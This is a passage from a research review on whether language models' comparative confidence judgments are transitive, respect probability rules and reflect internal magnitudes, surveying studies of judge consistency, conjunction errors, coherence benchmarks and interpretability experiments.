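Most of the evidence on ties and position effects comes from models that judge the quality of texts. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models choose the better of two long answers to a question. Among the testable triples of answers, the choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The models had to pick a winner, so some of these cycles may result from arbitrary choices between answers that seemed equally good.

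A judge that can declare a tie may also call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted both contradictions of this kind and circular preferences. At least one violation of either kind appeared in 11.7% of groups of four responses judged by GPT-4o, and in 32.4% of those judged by the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Most violations involved ties, but the researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, so the ties reflect position effects as well as verdicts of equality.

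Their remedy was to add up the probabilities of each verdict from both orders and choose the most likely one, which reduced GPT-4o's rate to 2.8%. But breaking ties arbitrarily can also remove contradictions, because if two responses are neighbors in the ranking, either can come first without creating a circle. The lower rate therefore does not establish that GPT-4o had a nearly complete ordering all along that position effects had concealed. Dorr and colleagues might expect such a hidden ordering, since they think that people who report no opinion still have a hidden degree of confidence.

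*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) provides clearer evidence about what a flipped verdict means. Six models compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, again in both orders. Verdicts flipped mostly when human ratings of the two texts were close. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the quarter furthest apart. When its verdict flipped, it favored the text shown first 97% of the time for readability but only 3% of the time for essays. The model evidently has no general preference for the first position, but position seems to determine its verdict when it can't otherwise rank the two texts.

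Brocai and Becker counted flipped verdicts as ties, as *TrustJudge* did, and found full circles in 0.0% of cases for every model on both tasks. In nearly all the violations, A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. Jahan and colleagues did find circles, which suggests that circles may largely disappear once we ignore choices that depend on position, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

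Preferring A to C while both tie with B is inconsistent if a tie means exact equality, but reasonable if a tie means that the judge has no opinion. In the second case, the judge's preferences are incomplete but need not violate transitivity. Suppose C is an essay, A is the same essay with one spelling mistake corrected, and B is a very different essay. A judge could prefer A to C without being able to compare either of them with B. Similarly, Konek's person with no view on metal prices may still have none after a small piece of news.

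The judge might instead miss small differences. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, the judge may notice only the difference between A and C. Flips concentrate on close pairs, which favors this explanation. A flipped verdict alone doesn't establish whether the judge misses small differences or has no way of weighing A against B, but researchers could test this by improving A step by step. If the judge merely misses small differences, a modest improvement should break the tie with B. If it has no way of weighing the two, the tie should survive much larger improvements.

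The criteria a judge applies may also change from pair to pair. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare the quality of six answers to each of 650 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict was unstable for 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and for 25% when a single model wrote them all. When the judge wrote down its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, unstable verdicts fell by 16%, and the number of changes needed to reach a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Shifting criteria therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

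People are not perfectly consistent at this task either. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare a sample of the same answers, and 33% of the verdicts on similar answers were unstable. But different students judged the two presentation orders, so this figure includes disagreement between students.

### When scores and choices conflict

If all of a model's judgments came from one ordering, its scores should rank items in the same order as its choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues had models score each response's quality from 1 to 5 and also compare responses directly. GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its choices for 28% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B's did for 23%. These figures include pairs where the model gave both responses the same score but preferred one, which is bound to happen often with only five scores.

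The researchers let the models score from 1 to 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. This finer scoring cut the rate of conflicts to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o. Coarse scores can't fully explain GPT-4o's conflicts, although position effects also produced ties in its choices.

Feng and colleagues found even less agreement between choices and scores on their harder task. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most consistent choices of the 13 models, but they matched its scores for only 33% of pairs when all the answers came from one model. GPT-5-Chat's choices were less consistent but matched its scores more often, at 42%. So a model can order answers fairly consistently when it compares them and order them differently when it scores them. If the same is true of confidence, a model's comparisons may not explain the numbers it states, even when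 those comparisons are consistent.

### Noise, several orderings or none

These inconsistencies could mean that a model has one ordering that noise obscures, that it switches between several orderings, or that it has no ordering apart from the answers a particular prompt produces.

For the better models on factual questions, a single ordering with uneven noise seems the most likely explanation. It explains why errors concentrate on close pairs, and it can account for Gemma 4 31B, whose answers need only one ordering but still violate strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence against a single ordering applies mainly to versions with uniform noise, which there is no good reason to expect, since a model knows much more about some cities and isotopes than others.

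The case for several orderings is stronger where a question allows more than one standard. Mixtures of orderings improved predictions for car accidents, where people also disagree about whom to protect, and fixing the criteria made judges of quality more consistent. Mixtures also improved predictions for half-lives, but those orderings may only be a convenient way to describe confusion about particular isotopes. To show that the orderings are more than a convenient description, researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from choices made together in one run.

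The best evidence that models have no ordering at all comes from the moral rankings that changed when the wrongs swapped places. A ranking that depends on which option comes first reflects the prompt as much as the model. But many verdicts on texts of clearly different quality stayed the same after the swap, so this conclusion should not extend to every pair. Models may have an incomplete ordering, with firm comparisons between items that are far apart and none between many that are close. When forced to choose between unranked items, they would then be swayed by position and other incidental features of the prompt, and the results could look like noise, a mixture of orderings or a cycle.

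None of these experiments asked a model which of two claims it was more confident in. Confidence judgments resemble the factual tasks because each claim is true or false, which leaves less room for rival standards. But a model could switch between standards, for example by sometimes judging how familiar a subject is and sometimes checking what it can recall. It may also be nearly certain of many claims, which would make most pairs close in confidence and flipped choices common. Position had little effect on average in Steyvers and colleagues' test of confidence, but an average doesn't show how many individual choices would flip.

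The choices that Shrivastava and colleagues collected would allow a first check. Each dataset should include all three comparisons for roughly 4,500 triples of questions. If far fewer than a quarter of these triples were circles, the model's comparisons would have a good deal of order. But the study wasn't designed to repeat each pair, so this check could not distinguish noise from a mixture.

A better test would present every pair of claims in both positions and in several wordings, and would include "equally confident" and "no opinion" as possible answers. If the model's majority choices between unrelated claims were transitive, some assignment of probabilities would fit them. Where the answer was "no opinion", researchers could check for a real gap in the ordering by adding a little evidence for one claim and repeating the question.

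## 2025 and 2026: From an ordering to credences

Even if a model's choices follow one transitive order, that isn't enough to infer probabilities from them. The order must also be consistent with the logical relations between the claims, or no probabilities will fit it, and it must include enough comparisons to narrow the probabilities down. Most confidence experiments use unrelated trivia questions, which can't test that consistency and leave the probabilities too loosely constrained. Any transitive ranking of such questions fits many different sets of probabilities. For example, the probabilities of fifty ranked claims could all lie between 0.51 and 1, or all between 0 and 0.49.

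### Claims that imply other claims

The simplest logical requirement is that a claim must rank at least as high as anything that implies it. People break this rule when they judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ibeling and colleagues include the rule among their core axioms, and it also follows from de Finetti's. For example, "Ann is a nurse" covers both the possibility that she is a nurse and a climber and the possibility that she is a nurse who doesn't climb, and adding the second possibility to the first can't lower the claim's rank.

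A test of transitivity can miss violations of the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves mountains, then ranks claims about her by how well they fit that description. It might put "climber" first, "nurse and climber" second and "nurse" last. This order is complete and transitive, but no probabilities fit it, because it places "nurse and climber" above "nurse".

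Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev on a problem of this kind. Jev is a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. It had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. In the original version of this well-known problem, Jev chose the occupation alone in all 500 trials. In an edited version, it wrongly chose the occupation plus activism in all 500, giving the correct answer a probability of less than 3% on average.

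As with Linda, one such comparison is enough to rule out every probability function, whatever Jev's other judgments are. Jev got the original version right every time, although the shorter claim there can also be read as "has this occupation and is *not* an activist". That reading would make Jev's answer to this version reasonable, but by itself it doesn't explain why Jev answered the two versions differently.

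The 500 trials repeat a single problem, 250 times with the answers in each order, so they show that Jev makes the mistake consistently on that problem but not that the mistake is common. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of these trials. It was right in every trial of eleven scenarios and wrong in every trial of nine. In two others, its accuracy was 0% with the answers in one order and 100% with them in the other.

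The contrast between the two versions suggests that Jev may have learned the answer to a famous problem rather than the rule behind it. The researchers say their results do not establish memorization, and the eleven scenarios that Jev always got right are some evidence that it can do more than recall one answer. Familiarity can also cause mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 answered an altered version of the problem with the solution to the original. Researchers studying a model's confidence ordering should therefore write new problems.

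General-purpose models seem to do better. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no violations of the rule for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3 on its English problems, and violation rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

### Numbers that fit together

Jev's numbers have other faults that matter less for its ordering. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it or do neither. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. This alone doesn't disturb the order, since probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.20, which add up to 1.14, still rank the labels sensibly. It becomes a problem when we compare different kinds of claims. "The label is *contradicts*"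 implies "the label is not *supports*", so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second. Jev's numbers broke rules of this kind by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of the checks.

Li and colleagues also tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Its token probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it stated its probabilities in words instead, it leaned slightly toward accepting both, so some of the incoherence comes from how the model is asked.

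The best current models are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose a model reads a news source's record and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the source being careful. It gives the source's latest story a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the story should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one to fit the others. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

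All seven models did almost perfectly on simple calculations that supplied every probability. On harder problems, about claims with several linked parts, DeepSeek V4-Pro made persistent errors even when every probability was given. Other problems used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, so the models had to form their own probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly inconsistent on those, by just under three points for probabilities near one half. Within every model, the least consistent answers also tended to be the least accurate.

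These results don't show that the same models would be coherent if they had to choose between claims. When a model judges the quality of texts, the scores it gives can conflict with its choices between them. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model's stated probabilities can also conflict with its comparisons of confidence.

### Recognizing the rules

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether 29 models recognize valid reasoning about likelihood, using 14,320 yes-or-no questions based on 13 inference patterns. The table shows the three valid patterns that use "at least as likely" and a tempting but invalid one. The examples are new, but the accuracy figures are the benchmark's averages over all the models.

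| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the train will be late | A late train is at least as likely as rain | Yes | 54.0% |
| A late train is at least as likely as rain, and rain is at least as likely as no rain | A late train is at least as likely as a punctual one | Yes | 60.4% |
| A late train is at least as likely as rain, and it will probably rain | The train will probably be late | Yes | 67.4% |
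| It will probably rain, and the train will probably be late | It will probably rain and the train will be late | No | 42.8% |

The first pattern is the rule that Jev broke. The second follows from additivity. If a late train is at least as likely as rain, then no rain is at least as likely as a punctual train. So if rain is also at least as likely as no rain, a late train is at least as likely as a punctual one. The last pattern fails because two claims that each have a probability of 0.6 can both be true with a probability as low as 0.2.

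A model that always answers "yes" would get half of an evenly mixed test right, so Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and used the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%.

These low scores understate what the better models know. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could, and half of the questions were negated. Accuracy was lowest, at 29.2%, on questions worded "Does it not follow that...?", but people often use this wording to ask for agreement. On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones, and for Opus 4.7 the figures were 89% and 87%. Most of the smaller models still failed on these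 questions.

The content of a question also affected the answers, though it shouldn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the mistake in the table's last row 96% of the time when the premises were about two people at one event, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. Recognizing a rule also doesn't guarantee following it. Many people who would agree that a detailed claim can't be likelier than a vaguer one still rank the more detailed claim about Linda as likelier.

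### A full test on five outcomes

To find out whether a model's comparisons fit any probabilities, researchers would need to ask for all of its comparisons on one topic. An ordering can satisfy de Finetti's axioms and still fit no probabilities only if there are at least five outcomes, so they could use the earlier example of a job with five candidates. They would tell the model that exactly one candidate will get the job, and describe the candidates without numbers so that it can't calculate its answers.

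With five candidates, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible claims about who will be chosen, from "none of them" to "one of the five", which form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 992 questions, each in a separate conversation. The model should be able to answer "equally confident" or "no opinion" instead of naming a claim.

In 211 of the pairs, one claim implies the other, as "a" implies "a or b", so the implied claim must not rank lower. The other 285 pairs amount to 90 different questions, because under additivity a candidate that both claims mention doesn't affect the comparison. For example, comparing "a or c" with "b or c" should give the same result as comparing a with b. That comparison comes up eight times, once for each combination of c, d and e (including none) that can be added to both sides. If the model ranked a's side higher in some of the eight and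 b's side higher in others, it would violate additivity.

A linear program could then look for five probabilities that fit all the answers. The basic version would reject a model for one inconsistent answer among hundreds, so researchers should instead penalize each violated comparison and find the probabilities with the lowest total penalty. They could compare that total with the one for simulated answers from a coherent agent that makes random errors, much as Chawla and colleagues did for transitivity.

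Failures of the cancellation condition would be very hard to spot this way. The employee's ordering in the refutation of de Finetti's conjecture is a lottery's ordering with two neighboring claims swapped. A model with that ordering would give 495 answers that fit the lottery's probabilities and one that doesn't, which would look like a slip. The four conflicting comparisons are also close calls in the lottery, and a model's choices in close calls tend to depend on the position of the options. Researchers would have to use the linear program to find the conflicting comparisons, then repeat those many times in different wordings to see whether the model's answers to all of them stay the same.

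No published study appears to have tested the cancellation condition on a language model. The checks by Li and colleagues involve only three labels, and with so few outcomes the condition adds nothing to de Finetti's axioms. For now, testing for simpler violations would probably be more informative, since ranking "a" above "a or b" is a more serious error than violating cancellation.

### Finding a number with a hundred tickets

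Passing this test would still leave a range of probabilities for each candidate. Comparisons with known chances can narrow that range because they provide the equal parts that de Finetti's method requires. Suppose we want a model's credence that the Danube is longer than 2,800 kilometers. We ask whether it is more confident in this claim or that a ticket drawn fairly from 100 numbered tickets will be between 1 and 50. If it chooses the claim, we ask again with tickets 1 to 75, and if it chooses the draw, with tickets 1 to 25. We then keep moving the upper number to the middle of the remaining range.

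| Tickets | More confident in | Credence lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | The claim | 0.50 and 1 |
| 1 to 75 | The draw | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| 1 to 62 | The claim | 0.62 and 0.75 |
| 1 to 68 | The claim | 0.68 and 0.75 |
| 1 to 71 | The claim | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| 1 to 73 | The draw | 0.71 and 0.73 |
| 1 to 72 | The claim | 0.72 and 0.73 |

Seven answers are always enough, because there are 100 intervals of this size and seven two-way answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128.

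The method is fast, but one wrong answer can throw off the result. If the model got the first answer wrong and the rest right, the search would end between 0.49 and 0.50, with no sign of the error. It would be safer to ask about many different numbers of tickets, several times each and in both orders. As the number of tickets grows, the model should switch from choosing the claim to choosing the draw only once. If it answers "no opinion" for some range, such as 20 to 70 tickets, researchers can search for each end of the range separately and report an interval.

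Researchers can also check the results against each other. The claim that the Danube is *not* longer than 2,800 kilometers should get a credence between 0.27 and 0.28. For the original claim, a lottery with 1,000 tickets should also give a result between 0.72 and 0.73. If it doesn't, the number depends on the lottery and is not a credence in the claim.

A more serious worry is that the model might first come up with a stated confidence, such as 72%, and then compare it with the number of tickets. In that case, the search would be a slow way of asking for a number and would not support comparativism. Results that cluster at 95%, as stated confidence often does, would be a warning sign. Lotteries with less convenient numbers might help, because 26 tickets out of 37 are harder to match with a familiar percentage.

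Nobody appears to have published such a test of a model's confidence in its own claims either.

### Gambles and decisions

The closest experiment concerns the meaning of words for probability. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two gambles for $100. One gave a numerical chance of winning, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, and the other described the chance with a word or phrase such as "likely". They asked each question 256 times and estimated the numerical chance at which the model would pick each gamble half the time. The table shows some of these estimates in percent, next to typical human interpretations of the same words.

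| Word | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 82.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Likely | 80 | 4.8 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| Possible | 60 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A value below 5 means the model usually preferred even the smallest stated chance. The paper concludes that the models rank the words consistently, but Qwen2.5-7B is a clear exception, since it preferred an "unlikely" win to a "likely" one.

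As in Savage's method, both gambles pay the same amount, $100, so the choice doesn't depend on how much a model values money. It might still depend on a dislike of vague odds, like the choices in Ellsberg's urn. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models directly for the probability that a word expresses. The average for "possible" was about 51%, far above the probability implied by the gambles that GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. The two studies mostly used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests that gambles and direct questions measure different things.

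The experiment also has more basic limits as a known-chance test. It measures how a model interprets the word "likely", not how confident it is in a claim, such as one about the Danube. Its ten-point steps are coarse. And because a model can't spend the $100 prize, it may choose between gambles by imitating people who can. Researchers could fix the first problem by replacing "likely" with a claim, and the last by asking the model about its confidence instead of offering a prize.

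In early trials with longer phrases, as the stated chance of winning rose, some models switched several times between that chance and a win described in words. Qwen2.5-7B took a 15% chance over a win described as "extremely certain". A binary search would have hidden this switching, because it always returns a single number.

A model's credence can also be inferred from its decisions when the costs of mistakes are specified. In an example from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a college can give a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. Changing the costs changes this threshold. A model that chooses support when the threshold is 0.09 but not when it is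 0.17 behaves as if its credence that the student will drop out lies between those values.

This works only if the model's choices follow from its credences. Yamin and colleagues found that small open models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and changed those probabilities when costs appeared in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a further check. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 in many cases and acts in only some of them. If the event is more common in the cases where the model acted, the model chose using information that the stated number leaves out, so that number isn't the belief behind its choices.

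Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that combined each model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it. The models' choices became much more coherent, often in unfamiliar subjects too. Coherence after such training is real behavior, but it is evidence about the training rather than about the earlier model.

### Found in the model or put there

The same issue arises when researchers impose the rules of probability on a model's internal states. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked whether a model has more coherent probabilities inside it than the ones it states. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as how likely it is to roll a 5, and paired each with its opposite, such as how likely it is to roll anything other than a 5. They recorded each question's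 embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside Gemma 2 9B just before the model answers.

They then trained a separate network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. The crucial step came next. When they flipped the sign of the first of the ten numbers, z, and left the other nine alone, the network had to produce the embedding of the *opposite* question. To succeed, it had to put whatever distinguishes an event from its opposite into z. The researchers treated z as log odds and converted it into a probability:

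P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

If z is 2, P is about 0.88. Flipping the sign gives 0.12, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

On 480 new questions, the sum of Gemma's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.038 for the recovered probabilities. Dividing each stated probability by the pair's total is a much simpler way to make them coherent, and it reduced the error to 0.002. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate. Their correlation with the true probabilities was 0.733, compared with 0.729 for the stated ones.

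Most of the coherence therefore came from the training, which rewarded the network for treating opposites as mirror images. When the researchers removed this requirement, the error rose to 0.346. The requirement alone can't explain why z tracks how probable an event is, because the network never saw the true probabilities or Gemma's stated ones, and many other properties change sign between a question and its opposite, such as whether it says "greater" or "less". Without the requirement, the best of the ten numbers still had a correlation of 0.717 with the true probabilities, so the embeddings evidently already contained information about which events are more probable.

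The exact values are more doubtful than the order. Doubling or halving z changes every probability except 0.5, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1. If z is 1 instead of 2, for example, they are 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.88 and 0.12. We therefore can't use the rule about opposites to determine which scale is right, and the researchers set the scale themselves with a scaling factor of 5. We can't even use the rule to determine which end of the scale means "probable", because it would still hold if we reversed the sign of z for every question.

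To fix the scale, researchers would need cases with more than two outcomes. Six equally likely faces of a die must each get 1/6, which allows only one value of z. This applies the old method of equal parts to a model's internal states instead of its answers. To separate what they find from what they put there, researchers could impose the rule about opposites during training, fix the scale with dice, and then use questions about other subjects to check rules that the training never used. If the recovered probability of "rain or snow" equaled the sum of the probabilities of "rain and no snow", "snow and no rain" and "rain and snow", the training could not explain the match. If only the imposed rule held, the numbers would be a product of the method.

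The same caution applies to the linear program for five outcomes. It can find the closest probabilities for any set of answers, even Jev's, by overriding the comparisons that don't fit. These probabilities fairly summarize the model's ordering if the program has to override very few comparisons, but if it has to override many, they describe an agent the researchers have constructed.

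## 2025 and 2026: Whether comparisons or magnitudes come first inside a model

A model might have a level of confidence in each claim that explains how it compares them, as runners' times explain their placings. Or the levels might only summarize its comparisons, as chess ratings summarize the results of games. Most of the experiments so far looked only at a model's answers, which makes it hard to tell which is true. Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, change it, and see which answers change.

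Suppose a model is more confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* than that the Danube is longer than 2,800 kilometers. It may have computed a magnitude for each claim and then compared the two. If so, it should compute that magnitude even when a prompt mentions only one of the claims. Increasing a claim's magnitude should make the model favor it more in comparisons with any other claim, and raise both its stated confidence in the claim and how readily it bets on it. The magnitude would then be more basic than the comparison, at least in the order of processing.

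Alternatively, the model may produce its verdict from features of the pair, without computing a confidence level for either claim. If so, researchers should be able to reverse the verdict on one pair without changing the verdicts on other pairs or the confidence numbers the model outputs, and no single value per claim should predict its verdicts well. Such findings would be evidence for comparativism.

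A third possibility would not clearly favor either side. A model's internal values for three claims might be 8, 5 and 4, while the rest of the model only checks which of two values is larger. Values of 100, 2 and 1 would then lead to the same choices. An opponent of comparativism could call the values more basic because they come before the comparisons. But since only their order affects the model's choices, a comparativist could call them a way of storing a ranking. The values would count clearly against comparativism only if the gaps or ratios between them also mattered, for example by determining how much larger a prize must be before the model bets on the less likely claim.

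### Numbers, units and rivers

Written numbers are the clearest case in which magnitudes come first. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers and traced how it found the answer. At each token, the model's activity is a list of 3,584 values, which we can picture as a point in space. The position of this point along one particular direction reflects the size of the written number. One part of the model copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two combine:

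x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the written numbers, f₁ and f₂ turn them into distances, and v₁ and v₂ are the directions along which those distances are measured. The directions are nearly at right angles, so the sum keeps the two distances separate, like the coordinates of a point on a map. Other parts of the model compare the numbers only after this step. When the researchers moved this point, the model's answers changed as they had predicted.

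The prompt supplies the magnitudes in this task, so we would expect the model to use them. But *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) found similar evidence for properties that a model has to recall. Changing a small part of the model's activity reversed its comparisons more often than random changes did, although the difference was smaller for latitudes.

Units complicate the picture. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models seemed to combine two simple cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, rather than convert both lengths to meters and compare 1.1 with 1.2. The cues conflict in this example because 110 is the larger numeral but the meter is the larger unit. The table shows how much of the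 variation in one model's preferences the researchers could predict from different information about metric lengths, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Information used | All pairs | Lengths within a factor of about 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The true ratio of the two lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

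The true lengths predict little in the last column, as expected, since the lengths there hardly differ. But the two cues still predict most of the variation, and changing the internal activity that corresponds to them shifted the models' answers.

A model that relies on such cues can rank two lengths without computing either of them, which is the kind of process a comparativist might hope to find. It can also produce odd rankings. If it weighted both cues equally, it would rank 5 m above 4 m but tie 300 cm with both, because 300 cm has the larger numeral and the smaller unit. The cues may still depend on magnitudes, since the model has to work out that 110 is more than 1.2.

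Lehmann and colleagues found that models' choices between items such as rivers often contradicted the figures the models gave for those items. The figures ranked the items correctly much more often than the choices did, so the models often chose wrongly when their own figures would have given the right answer.

A simple formula could predict many of these choices from three surface cues: which item came first, which was more famous, and which was more strongly associated with words such as "longest". It averaged between 59% and 69% accuracy for the three smallest models. It also predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own figures did, which implies that these models contradicted their figures in more than three choices out of ten. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favored. The chance of a correct answer was roughly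 10% to 25% higher when the more famous item was also the larger one.

Larger models relied more on their figures, especially when the figures were accurate and far apart. In some larger models, about 80% of the choices that had fit both the figures and the cues stayed the same after the researchers swapped the two items.

Letting three Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The rate at which their answers agreed with their own figures rose by nearly as much but stayed far below 100%. Sometimes a model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce figures to justify it. In other cases the figures changed. Asked directly for the heights, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it reasoned about which was lower, it recalled heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis,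 contradicting the figures it gave when asked directly.

A choice that contradicts a model's stated figures may therefore depend on a magnitude. A model that picks the more famous river may be comparing how famous the two rivers are, which is the wrong magnitude for the question, while one that picks whichever river comes first is hardly comparing rivers. These results count against the idea that models always look up two numbers and compare them, but they give comparativists little positive support.

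### A signal that changes behavior

Confidence may work differently from length, because it isn't given in the prompt or listed in any reference book. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence affects whether a model answers a question or declines. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. Separately, they had the model rate its confidence with phrases such as "highly likely". They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline.

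GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the time. Its earlier token-based confidence predicted when it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant information online. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence causes these decisions, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it barely did. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first, and added the difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions. The model declined 28.2% of the time without this intervention,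 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push in the opposite direction.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because they measured the change in confidence partly by the probability the model gave to declining, and a model that gives declining a lower probability will naturally decline less. They also used that probability to select the 50 questions, so the direction they found may reflect willingness to answer as well as confidence in the answer.

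In another test, they told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected whether it answered. For GPT-4o, one extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point increase in the threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The equivalent offset was 1.05 points for DeepSeek's model and 0.66 for Gemma. The confidence signal is therefore graded, but it has no obvious common unit across models.

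Internal confidence also may not be a single magnitude. Token-based and stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer even after the researchers controlled for the other. Gemma's activity just before it answered contained information about both. The researchers conclude that the model's internal confidence has several dimensions. If so, one claim could rank above another on one dimension and below it on a second, like Keynes's books that match in either leather or color. The result of a comparison might then depend on which dimension the prompt leads the model to use.

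The timing favors magnitudes more clearly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that a model forms a representation of confidence while answering, before the prompt asks for a rating, and retrieves it later. The model has no second question to compare with the first, though a comparativist could reply that it may still have compared rival answers to the same question. Kumaran and colleagues found almost no trace of either kind of confidence in Gemma until it had read the options, but this is weak support for comparativism because no model could be confident in an option before reading it.

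### One scale for sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single number per case can account for a model's answers to many different questions about that case. Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a survey experiment produced the higher average. One question asked for a numerical probability, two offered five levels of likelihood, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

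The paper infers a belief z, between 0 and 1, from a model's answers about a case. For each decision, it assumes that

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

where α and β depend on the question. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the model says "yes" about 16% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 88% of the time when z is 0.4.

For the most capable models, the beliefs inferred from stated likelihoods predicted the decisions well, and those inferred from decisions predicted the stated likelihoods well. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number per case made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues, who found several dimensions, but they studied mostly older models that answered immediately. Here the models reasoned before each answer, which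 may have helped them combine different signals into one judgment.

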